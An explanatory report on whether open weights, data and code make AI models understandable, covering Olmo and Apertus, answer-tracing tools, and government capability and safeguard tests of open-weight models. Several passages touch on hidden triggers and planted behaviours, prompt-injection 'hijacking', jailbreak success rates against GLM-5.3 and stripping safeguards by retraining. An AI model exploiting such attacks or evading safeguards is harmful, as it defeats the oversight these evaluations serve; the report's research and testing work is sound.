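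Value judgements are also harder to find in an AI model than in an energy model. In an energy model, the discount rate is set in one place, where a critic can change it. An AI model may also favour some interests over others, for instance by treating a doubtful claim as probably fraudulent, but this tendency can be spread across millions of weights. Publishing the weights does not reveal that the judgement exists or who made it.

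#### Why it might apply less

Energy researchers wanted readers to understand the reasoning behind the advice because there was no other way to judge it. People have less need to follow the reasoning if they can check the results. Doctors were right to prescribe aspirin for about 70 years before scientists worked out how it relieves pain, because they could see that it worked.

On this view, the main value of weights is that they allow independent tests. This benefit is large and doesn't depend on anyone understanding the weights, so it is a mistake to ask whether they are comprehensible. A regulator that relies on an online service can test only what the company lets it test. With the weights, it can choose its own questions, use confidential records, try to break the safeguards and repeat the tests later.

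#### Which argument is better depends on the decision

The argument from testing is convincing for the benefits office's letters because the task is narrow, staff can recognise a mistake, and they can keep checking samples once the system is in use. If officials insisted on understanding the weights first, they would wait a long time and gain little.

Testing provides much weaker evidence about rare or concealed behaviour, such as a hidden trigger or an attempt to sabotage a computer network. Testers may never create the conditions that bring out the behaviour, and a single failure could be very harmful. A regulator therefore has good reason to want evidence from inside the model as well, although current methods can provide only some of it.

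An AI model's advice is especially hard to check when a government asks it the kind of question that energy models answer, such as whether a region should build power lines and import its electricity. Nobody can compare the advice with results for decades, so testing the model on other tasks gives only indirect reassurance, and nobody can trace the advice back through the weights. The government would do better to ask the AI model to write an explicit energy model, with named prices and constraints, that government experts could read, change and run.

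## Does publishing the training code and data as well make an AI model comprehensible?

Publishing the training code and data makes an AI model much easier to investigate, but an expert still cannot retrace its results as she could with an open energy model. A fully open release usually also includes checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Researchers have used these materials to find out what a model's training data contained, when the model learned a skill and which training examples made it more likely to answer dangerous requests. But nobody can yet trace an ordinary answer from the training data, through the weights, to the output.

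### What Olmo and Apertus released

Two families of models, Olmo and Apertus, show how far openness currently goes. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, released Olmo 3 in late 2025. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025 and version 1.5 in October 2026. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) and *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) list what each release contains. Both papers measure training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

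| | Olmo 3 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 7 billion and 32 billion weights | 8 billion and 70 billion weights |
| Training data | About 5.9 trillion tokens (5.5 trillion for the larger model), plus up to 200 billion for later stages | 15 trillion tokens of text for version 1.0, then about 4 trillion (smaller model) or 2 trillion (larger model) of text, images and audio |
| Access to the data | The mix used in training and the 9-trillion-token pool it came from | A list of the datasets, all openly downloadable, with versions and licences, and the code that prepares them |
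| Checkpoints | All that the team saved | The major ones |
| Other material | Post-training data, training and testing code, training logs | Post-training data, training and testing code, a charter of the values behind the model's behaviour |

Anyone who downloads the finished Apertus models must first agree to an acceptable-use policy. Other developers have published fully open models. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* describes one from September 2026 with 16 billion weights, trained on AMD's chips and released with checkpoints from every major training stage.

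Ettinger and colleagues compared an updated Olmo model with the first version of Apertus and with Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Apertus 1.0 70B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 78.1 | 0.1 | 70.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.5 | 27.9 | 67.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 83.3 | 9.7 | 90.2 |
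| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.4 | 70.2 | 88.8 |

Olmo performs close to the level of an open-weight model of the same size. Apertus 1.0 did much worse, but it had no step-by-step reasoning mode, which helps a great deal with competition maths. Version 1.5 has one, and Xu and colleagues report that it raises the smaller model's maths scores by up to 20 points.

Both families are far from the frontier. Qwen 3 32B was a mid-sized model in 2025, and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 50 times as many weights as the larger Olmo model. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models trail open-weight ones, and the strongest open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Findings about Olmo may therefore not hold for the models that worry governments most.

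### Searching what a model has read

An auditor of a fully open model can search its training data for a particular false claim about a drug, which she could not do with only a description of the data.

She can also check whether a test's questions were in a model's training data. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) used stories in which a character has a false belief, for instance because someone moved an object while the character was away. A model trained on the same stories might simply repeat the answers. After testing many models, the researchers did their detailed work on OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 family, partly because they could be certain that its training data did not contain their stories. The model could still have read similar ones. The researchers write that testing their explanation further would require training a model on text without any stories in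 the usual format.

Researchers can misinterpret their results when they cannot see a model's training data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Ettinger and colleagues cite studies in which spurious rewards, given regardless of whether the answer was right, improved test scores about as much as real ones. One explanation is that the test problems had appeared in the models' earlier training data, so almost any further training brought out memorized answers. Outsiders cannot confirm this for an open-weight model whose data are secret. Ettinger and colleagues therefore released a version of Olmo for such experiments, after removing overlaps between its reinforcement learning problems and its earlier training data.

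### Tracing an answer to the training text

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a free tool that finds word-for-word matches between an OLMo model's answer and its training data. For the largest OLMo 2 model, that means searching 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens, in five steps:

1. It finds every passage in the answer that also appears in the training data, and extends each one as far as the match goes. A passage cannot run past the end of a sentence.
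2. It keeps the most distinctive passages, one for every 20 tokens in the answer, or 23 for an average answer. To measure distinctiveness, it multiplies together how common each token is. If "of" makes up 1 token in 40 and "the" 1 in 25, "of the" scores 1 in 1,000. If "Space" makes up 1 in 20,000 and "Needle" 1 in 500,000, "Space Needle" scores 1 in 10 billion, so the tool would keep it first.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents containing each passage, picking at random if there are more.
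4. It joins overlapping passages, and combines extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their words match the user's question and the whole answer, and highlights the most relevant.

The first step is fast because Ai2 has built an index in advance that lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. A search can discard half of the list at a time, so about 42 halvings narrow 4.6 trillion positions down to one.

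When OLMo wrote a sentence about the Space Needle and the 1962 World's Fair, for example, the tool found the same words in the training data. For most documents from the main stage of training, a user can see the address of the original web page and judge whether to trust the page. But many results are only loosely related to the answer. During development, a human expert rated the relevance of the documents found for 98 answers on a scale from 0 to 3, and the top-ranked document scored 1.9 on average.

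Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the answer, or as evidence that the answer is true. Suppose OLMo writes that a drug is safe in pregnancy, and the tool finds the same sentence on a web forum. The model might have learned the claim from many other pages that worded it differently, and might have written the same thing without the forum post. To show that the post mattered, someone would have to retrain the model without it and see whether the answer changed.

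The tool can also miss a document that mattered. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables. The tool worked well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, the true source no longer ranked first because the new names broke up the match.

Value judgements are harder still to trace. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) examined OLMo 2's answers to moral questions in several languages. It found few word-for-word matches with the training data, mostly in the reasoning around a judgement rather than in the verdict. The model probably did not copy its verdicts, but this does not show where they came from.

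### Estimating which data mattered

Nobody can afford to retrain a large model once for every document, so researchers estimate the effect instead. Training on a document moves each weight slightly up or down. There is also a set of small movements that would make the model more likely to answer a given test question correctly. If the two sets mostly agree, the document probably helped. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

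influence = d₁q₁ + d₂q₂ + …

Here d₁ is how far the document moves the first weight, q₁ is the change in that weight that would help with the question, and the sum covers all the weights. In a model with only two weights, a document that moves them by (0.2, −0.1) has an influence of 0.08 on a question for which the helpful change is (0.3, −0.2). A document that moves them by (−0.2, 0.1) has an influence of −0.08.

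Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used a more refined version in *Capability Provenance in Language Models* to investigate which kinds of text support social reasoning in the smaller Olmo 3 model. They needed a model with public training data because the estimate means little for a document the model may never have seen. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, they sampled about 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents, or 0.45%, from 576 categories that combine a topic with a format. They then estimated each category's influence on four tests, two of reasoning and two of factual knowledge.

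The social reasoning test depended unusually heavily on literature, customer support and question-and-answer threads, and writing about social life. The other three tests depended more on explanatory text such as technical documentation. Even the test of social science knowledge looked more like the science tests than like the social reasoning test.

The team then tried to make the model "unlearn" the most influential documents in the literature category. Its social reasoning score fell further than when they did the same with random literature documents. This comparison rules out the possibility that removing any literature would have done as much harm. But Matlin and colleagues call the result only "partial causal validation", and unlearning a document is not the same as never having trained on it. They also found the scores for individual documents too noisy to use by themselves. Their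 method can link a broad ability to a broad kind of writing, but a benefits office could not use it to find out which documents led a model to reject a particular claim.

A second study looked at a much smaller dataset and got closer to individual examples. In preference training, a late stage of post-training, developers show a model pairs of responses and train it to favour the better one. As Ai2 reported in September 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire found that preference training improved Olmo's general abilities but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as those presented as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in which the preferred response encouraged compliance with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. It could then change the data and test whether the problem shrank.

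Ai2 had published all these pairs, and each one is readable. Yet the Goodfire team wrote that the instructions implied by such a dataset "cannot be naively inspected, understood, and debugged", because they emerge from hundreds of thousands of choices taken together. The same method found that training had made Olmo more willing to write stories in which characters in a pond pass gas and kill the fish, which nobody would have searched for. Publishing the data made both discoveries possible, but they also required specialists and a new method.

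### Repeating the training

Someone with the data and code can in principle train the model again, which is the closest equivalent to rerunning an energy model. Training the larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2 per chip per hour:

56 days × 24 hours × 1,024 chips × $2 ≈ $2.75 million

This excludes the research that produced the recipe. A government could pay for one such run, but comparing ten versions of the data would cost $27.5 million, and a frontier model would cost far more. Smith and colleagues note that limited access to computing power restricts who can take part, even when the code and models are open.

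A rerun would also be unlikely to produce identical weights. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. With three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. When many chips share the work, the order can vary from run to run, and small differences grow over millions of steps. Anyone checking a rerun should therefore compare how the two models behave rather than expect their files to match.

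Researchers can use less computation by restarting from a late checkpoint and repeating only the last stage of training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) did this with a small OLMo 2 model to study the test models that interpretability researchers build by planting a known behaviour. In one version, the researchers altered about 1.2% of the original preference data so that the model would favour Italian food, then ran that stage again. In another, they gave the finished model the same quirk through extra training. How easily interpretability methods could detect a quirk depended strongly on how it had been trained in. The probes' reliable detection of a hidden trigger may therefore be weak evidence that they could detect a behaviour that arose in some other way.

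Checkpoints also show when a model learned something. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) took about 20 checkpoints from each of nine models to study the order in which skills appear. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) compared ten checkpoints of an OLMo 2 model with human brain activity.

Ai2 has since made this kind of work much cheaper. Its *Introducing Olmicro* announced five small models in November 2026, with 1,707 checkpoints between them. The main stage of training for the smallest takes about a day on one machine with eight chips. A university can afford to repeat that many times, although a model with 275 million weights may lack the abilities that make frontier models hard to understand.

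### What stays obscure

An energy model's code contains the equations that produce its results, but an AI model's training code contains only the procedure for adjusting the weights. Most of that code would be the same if the developer trained the model entirely on cookbooks, so an expert can read every line without learning what the model will do.

The training data are also readable, but there is far too much text for people to read it all. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens come to roughly 4.4 trillion words. If 1,000 people each read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, they would need almost 150 years to finish. Software can search and sort the text, but a search only finds what someone thought to look for.

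Some of the data also come from other AI models. Olmo's post-training data, for example, include synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning. An auditor can read these examples, but if the model that generated them has secret training data, she cannot trace them further back.

The files also don't fully record what the developers left out. A researcher can compare Olmo's 9-trillion-token pool with the final mix to see which texts the team dropped or repeated, but the pool contains only text that the team had already collected and cleaned. Apertus's developers, for good reasons, left out websites that had opted out of automated collection, even from copies that others had made before the opt-out. If many newspapers opted out, the model would have learned less from journalism, and searching its data would not show what was missing. The invented region's energy model had a similar gap, because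 its files had no entry for power lines that residents might block.

Apertus's charter does address a common complaint about energy models, that modellers leave their value judgements unstated. Xu and colleagues treat "open values" as part of full openness, alongside open weights, data, code and recipes. A minister could read the charter and disagree with it, but she would still need tests to find out how closely the model follows it.

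### Why developers withhold their data

Copyright is probably the hardest objection to answer. A developer who publishes a dataset containing copyrighted books distributes copies of them, which may be unlawful even where training on them is not. Publishing the dataset also gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. But keeping it secret does not hide everything in it. *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of 200 books several open-weight models had memorised. The amount varied enormously, and in extreme cases a model could be made to reproduce nearly a whole book.

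Developers could avoid the problem by using only text they are allowed to share, as the Apertus team tried to do. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) adds to the supply of such text, with 983,004 public domain volumes from Harvard Library. Their 242 billion tokens equal only about 4% of Olmo 3's main training mix, and public domain books tend to be old.

Özcan and colleagues accept privacy and competition as legitimate reasons for withholding parts of a model, but say developers should then state more precisely what they are releasing. Web pages contain names, addresses and medical stories, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a tracing tool makes personal, copyrighted and toxic text easier to find. The Apertus team removed personal information before training, although no filter catches everything. Ai2 has developed FlexOlmo, a modular design that a Danish project is using to pool expertise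 without pooling sensitive data. The design lets organisations build a model together, but it does not help outsiders see what the model learned from.

The competition argument is strong for a company that sells access to its models, because its choice and preparation of data may be among its main advantages. Ai2 publishes everything about Olmo, which still comes close to open-weight models of the same size. But Ai2 does not need to make a profit, and the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded it $152 million to build open AI infrastructure for science (Ai2, *Open by design*, 2026). A company without such funding would take a bigger risk by publishing everything.

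Developers can also argue that full openness would help people misuse AI. If a developer has removed instructions for making a toxin, publishing the unfiltered training data would give readers the text it wanted to keep from the model. This is a good reason to withhold dangerous documents, but a poor one for withholding trillions of words of ordinary text. The argument is also less convincing from developers who publish their weights, since other people can retrain those models to remove the safeguards.

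Most of these objections are to making the data public. A developer could instead let a regulator search the data on the developer's own machines, check it for leaked test questions and trace selected answers back to it. The regulator could learn much of what the Olmo researchers learned without the developer handing over copyrighted books or trade secrets. But the public would have to trust the regulator's results, and independent researchers couldn't find problems that nobody had asked the regulator to look for.

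## What have governments learned by testing open-weight models?

Governments have learned roughly how capable the leading open-weight models are, how far they trail the best closed ones and how readily they help with dangerous requests. They learned this from behavioural tests, which are based on a model's outputs and so don't require its training data or an explanation of its weights.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published the most detailed evaluations. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. NIST has since renamed it, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists assessing AI systems from "adversaries" among its duties. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so CAISI has tested several of them.

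### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight?

In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights. It committed to a set of tests in advance so that it could not choose them based on the results. It ran the model on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. To check its setup, it repeated GPQA-Diamond, a science test, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score.

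The nine tests covered five fields. Two were "held out", meaning that the questions were not public and so were unlikely to be in any model's training data. These are the percentages that V4 Pro and two closed US models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, got right:

| Field | Test | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 (partly estimated) | 46 | 71 |
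| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 94 | 99 |

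According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI got the same result as DeepSeek on the one published score it checked, so the difference does not mean that DeepSeek published false scores. The two organisations reached different answers mostly because they chose different tests. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three maths tests and one of the science tests, but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. A developer who reported mainly tests like the first four could honestly call the models equals.

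Two of the three large gaps were on the held-out tests, so V4 Pro may look better than it is when the questions are public. But V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which was not held out, so leaked questions can't be the whole explanation. V4 Pro may be worse at abstract puzzles and long programming or security tasks than at exam questions.

### How CAISI turns nine scores into one

To say that a model is eight months behind, CAISI needs a single number for its capability. It uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. If a student passes questions that most others fail, the method rates the student as more able, and if able students fail a question, it rates the question as harder. CAISI treats AI models as the students. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the method assumes that:

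chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When θ equals δ, the chance is 50%. A computer searches for the values of θ and δ that best fit all the models' results on all the tasks. For the V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI used 35 models and 16 benchmarks (sets of test tasks), including older ones. It gave the five fields equal weight.

CAISI then converts capability into points. A model with 200 more points than another has about three times the odds of solving any given task, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. V4 Pro scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving (odds of 1 to 1), Opus 4.6, which is 199 points ahead, would have odds of about 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. GPT-5.5, which is 460 points ahead, would have odds of about 13 to 1, or a 93% chance.

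The same gap makes less difference on easy tasks. Where V4 Pro succeeds 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1. Tripling them gives 27 to 1, or 96%. All these models score above 90% on the maths tests, so those tests barely separate them.

CAISI puts the uncertainty in V4 Pro's score at 28 points either way. That margin is based on the assumption that one number can describe a model, which is only partly true of V4 Pro, since it is ahead of Opus 4.6 in maths and well behind in software. A university that wanted a maths tutor might reasonably choose V4 Pro. Giving maths the same weight as cyber skills is also a judgement about what matters, like treating lowest cost as the goal of an energy model, although CAISI states it openly.

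A minister could easily misunderstand "eight months behind". It does not mean that V4 Pro matches GPT-5 at every task, or that DeepSeek will catch up with US developers in eight months, since they will have improved their own models by then.

### The Kimi and GLM models

CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found the best US models ahead on almost every benchmark. That November, CAISI evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release. It improved only modestly on an earlier DeepSeek model and trailed leading US models on cyber and software tasks that required it to act on its own.

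The more unusual result was that Kimi K2 Thinking was censored most heavily in Chinese. When CAISI asked it questions in Chinese, its answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English. In Spanish and Arabic, the model was hardly censored at all. CAISI also found that the model's downloads in its first month were only a tenth of those for DeepSeek R1.

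Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called it probably the most capable open-weight model at that point. Overall it was similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai had claimed that at coding it fell between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, the held-out software test. This was the second time a developer's claims were more favourable than the government's results.

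CAISI tested GLM-5.2's cyber skills, safeguards and resistance to hijacking, areas where Z.ai had published no results. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in an email or document to make the model misbehave. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of the tasks that asked it to develop attacks without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than US models did and less often than other Chinese models. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it.

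The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models on 70 short security tasks and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed like the closed Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated attacks, it was closer to a model almost seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, so open-weight models were catching up.

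CAISI had also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in cyber skills. Two governments reached the same conclusion using largely different tests, which is stronger evidence than either result alone.

The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 at cyber tasks but well below the best closed models, even though Artificial Analysis had ranked it close behind them for general intelligence. In a simulated 32-step attack, K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test does not show that K3 could break into a well-protected organisation.

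### GLM-5.3 and a test that went wrong

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), publishing through Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry, at the research group Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on cyber skills.

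On 2 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported, based on GLM-5.2, that advanced attack skills had spread only to a limited extent among open-weight models. It then tested GLM-5.3 on the same 41 tasks, known as ExploitBench. The newer model scored 0.61 out of 16, far below its predecessor's 2.80, according to the Japanese news article *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

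The staff were surprised and read the logs, which showed that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that controlled how the testing software handled the model's reasoning, and ran the tests again. This time GLM-5.3 scored 8.34, ahead of GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The institute could not say which change had raised the score.

Other organisations had used the same benchmark, so it is possible to compare their results, converted here to percentages of the maximum score:

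| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | | 54% |
| CAISI | 21% | 61% (best of three attempts per task) |
| UK AISI and CAISI together | 24% | |
| Japan, first attempt | 18% | 4% |
| Japan, after changing the settings | 21% | 52% |

Apart from Japan's first attempt, the results are fairly close. But a government that had stopped there would have told its ministers that the most capable model in the table was nearly harmless. The Japanese institute concluded that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions does not show that a model lacks it. Attackers can change the settings too, and they have no time limit.

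### What the results owed to published weights

CAISI did not need published weights for most of its scores. It gave GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 the same tests as V4 Pro without having their weights, by sending questions to a cloud service and recording the answers. The two institutes were also able to test Kimi K3, and published their first results four days before Moonshot AI was due to release the weights. K3's hosting setup limited them to a selection of tests, so their estimate of its overall cyber skill came from a single benchmark and was less certain than usual.

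When CAISI measured what the closed US models could do, it used versions with some safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers can't get these versions, so CAISI presumably needed the developers' help.

Open weights mainly let CAISI test models independently of their developers. It downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not refuse permission or see the held-out questions. CAISI warns that results might differ on Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services, especially for safeguards. Other governments could also test the same files, so Japan's institute did not need an arrangement with CAISI to compare results.

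A developer could give a trusted government most of these benefits by sharing the weights privately. Governments with less influence would probably struggle to get such an agreement, so they gain more from public weights.

The published evaluations included few tests that require access to a model's weights. CAISI points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, but it did not test GLM-5.2 with the built-in safeguards removed. Its refusal results, which CAISI calls a lower bound, therefore show what a person could get by asking the model, not what a skilled criminal could get by retraining it.

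It also has a duty to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours like the one Hubinger and colleagues planted in their models. Its reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 describe tests of the models' outputs but no examination of their internal activity. AISI says some of its safety research does require weights, including work by its Model Transparency team. Governments have so far used the weights mostly as a convenient way to run the models.

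### Tests that outsiders cannot check

If a government publishes a score from a secret test, nobody else can tell whether the questions were sensible or the marking was fair. DeCarolis and colleagues argued that outsiders should be able to repeat any energy analysis meant to inform public policy, and PortBench fails that standard. One of the three large gaps between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 is on PortBench, and CAISI relied on the test to dispute Z.ai's claim about coding. CAISI did not publish an estimate of V4 Pro's lag that excludes the two held-out tests, so readers can't tell how much the eight-month estimate depends on them.

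Some readers will also doubt that CAISI is neutral. Its duties include working to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards", where SI stands for super intelligence, and it mostly reports that US models are ahead. This gives other countries good reason to want to check its results, though it isn't evidence that CAISI has rigged a test.

CAISI uses held-out tests because they are "uncontaminated" by training data. Publishing a test may make it less useful, whereas an energy model works just as well after it is published. Even held-out tests may not stay secret, and CAISI notes that a few outside organisations may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 questions.

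CAISI doesn't publish the malicious cyber requests and sensitive biology questions it uses to test safeguards, probably in part because they could help people who want to misuse a model.

Most of the tests are public, which weakens the objection. Of the nine capability benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 report, only PortBench is secret. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75% and Opus 4.8 at 87%. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat that comparison, and it also counts against Z.ai's claim. The British, Japanese and Epoch AI results provide further checks, but only on cyber skills, so they can't confirm how far V4 Pro lags overall.

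CAISI could answer more of the criticism without giving up the secrecy it needs. It could report each capability estimate with and without the held-out tests, publish old questions when it replaces them, and let another government's institute grade a sample of the answers. It has already promised a detailed description of PortBench.

### What it takes to run the tests

CAISI ran V4 Pro on chips such as Nvidia's H200, which has 141 gigabytes of memory. The model's 800 gigabytes of weights require at least six H200s, and machines usually come with eight. Renting eight would cost about $770 a day at $4 per chip per hour, double the price that Ettinger and colleagues assumed for training Olmo.

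Individual tests are also fairly cheap. The Japanese institute estimated that running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks cost about $679 and took 74 hours. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 cost $46, and it ran ten. The total cost rises when a government compares many models, as CAISI did with 35.

Finding staff is probably the bigger obstacle. Someone has to get a model with a trillion weights running properly and notice when a result looks wrong. CAISI found that leaving out a standard instruction from Z.ai lowered GLM-5.2's maths scores by 5% to 10%. Writing new tests takes specialists in each field. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack on its simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. Building the network took at least as much expertise. Governments compete with AI companies for people with these skills, and the companies can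 usually pay more.

Probably few governments can do this work, though no public list shows which ones. An international network of government AI institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Membership did not prove a country could test a frontier model, and some governments outside the network, such as China's, surely have the means. But no country in Latin America or South Asia belonged to it, and Kenya was the only member from Africa.

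Governments without such an institute can find answers to many of their questions about what a model can do in the American and British reports, but they can't assume that those answers hold in their own languages. Kimi K2 Thinking was far more censored in Chinese than in English, and CAISI tested it in only four languages. A ministry in Nairobi that wants to offer an open-weight model to schools would need to know how it responds in Swahili. The ministry could rent a machine for a few days and have teachers write several hundred questions and mark the answers, which would take far less money and expertise than building a cyber test.

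## Do developers who release weights also document their models?

On average, developers who release weights disclose somewhat more about their models than developers who don't. But the average is high because of IBM and AI21 Labs. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open-weight models are much better known, disclose less than most of the leading closed developers. The best evidence comes from an index of how transparent AI companies are, and from grades for the training data summaries that EU law requires.

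### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, known as indicators. (A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks.) A company gets one point for each piece of information it discloses about its flagship model. The questions fall into three groups:

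- 34 cover what went into the model, such as training data, computing power and code.
- 30 cover the model itself, including its architecture, test results, risks and release.
- 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model, which uses the company forbids and how it handles incidents.

Seven companies wrote reports on their own models. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Each company could then correct or add to its report, which raised scores by about 10 points on average. The index covers only companies, so it excludes Olmo, which comes from a non-profit, and Apertus, which comes from public institutions.

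Developers do not get credit for every disclosure. DeepSeek wrote that it trained the base model behind R1 on web pages and e-books, and elsewhere that it licenses data from other companies. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes both statements but gives DeepSeek no point for explaining how it acquires data.

| Company | Flagship model | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | 95 |
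| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | 35 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | Open | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | 26 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | Closed | 18 |
| Midjourney | V7 | Closed | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | 14 |

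The mean is 40.69, which the paper's summary gives as 40 and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) website as 41.

The five open-weight developers averaged 50 and the eight closed ones 35, but without IBM the open-weight average would be 39. The median, which a single very high score barely affects, is 32 for the open-weight developers and 37 for the closed ones. A randomly chosen open-weight developer would outscore a randomly chosen closed one 60% of the time, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

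DeepSeek and Alibaba may have lost points by not writing their own reports. Companies that wrote their own averaged 54, while those whose reports the researchers compiled averaged 25. But companies that decline to write one probably disclose less anyway.

### What comes with the weights

The totals hide a clear pattern in what the two groups disclose. This table shows the percentage of indicators that three well-known open-weight developers and three leading closed ones met on several topics:

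| Topic | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Meta | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 75 | 75 | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Properties of the training data | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Computing power | 44 | 11 | 22 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Risks | 20 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Safeguards | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Monitoring after release | 0 | 0 | 29 | 57 | 43 | 71 |

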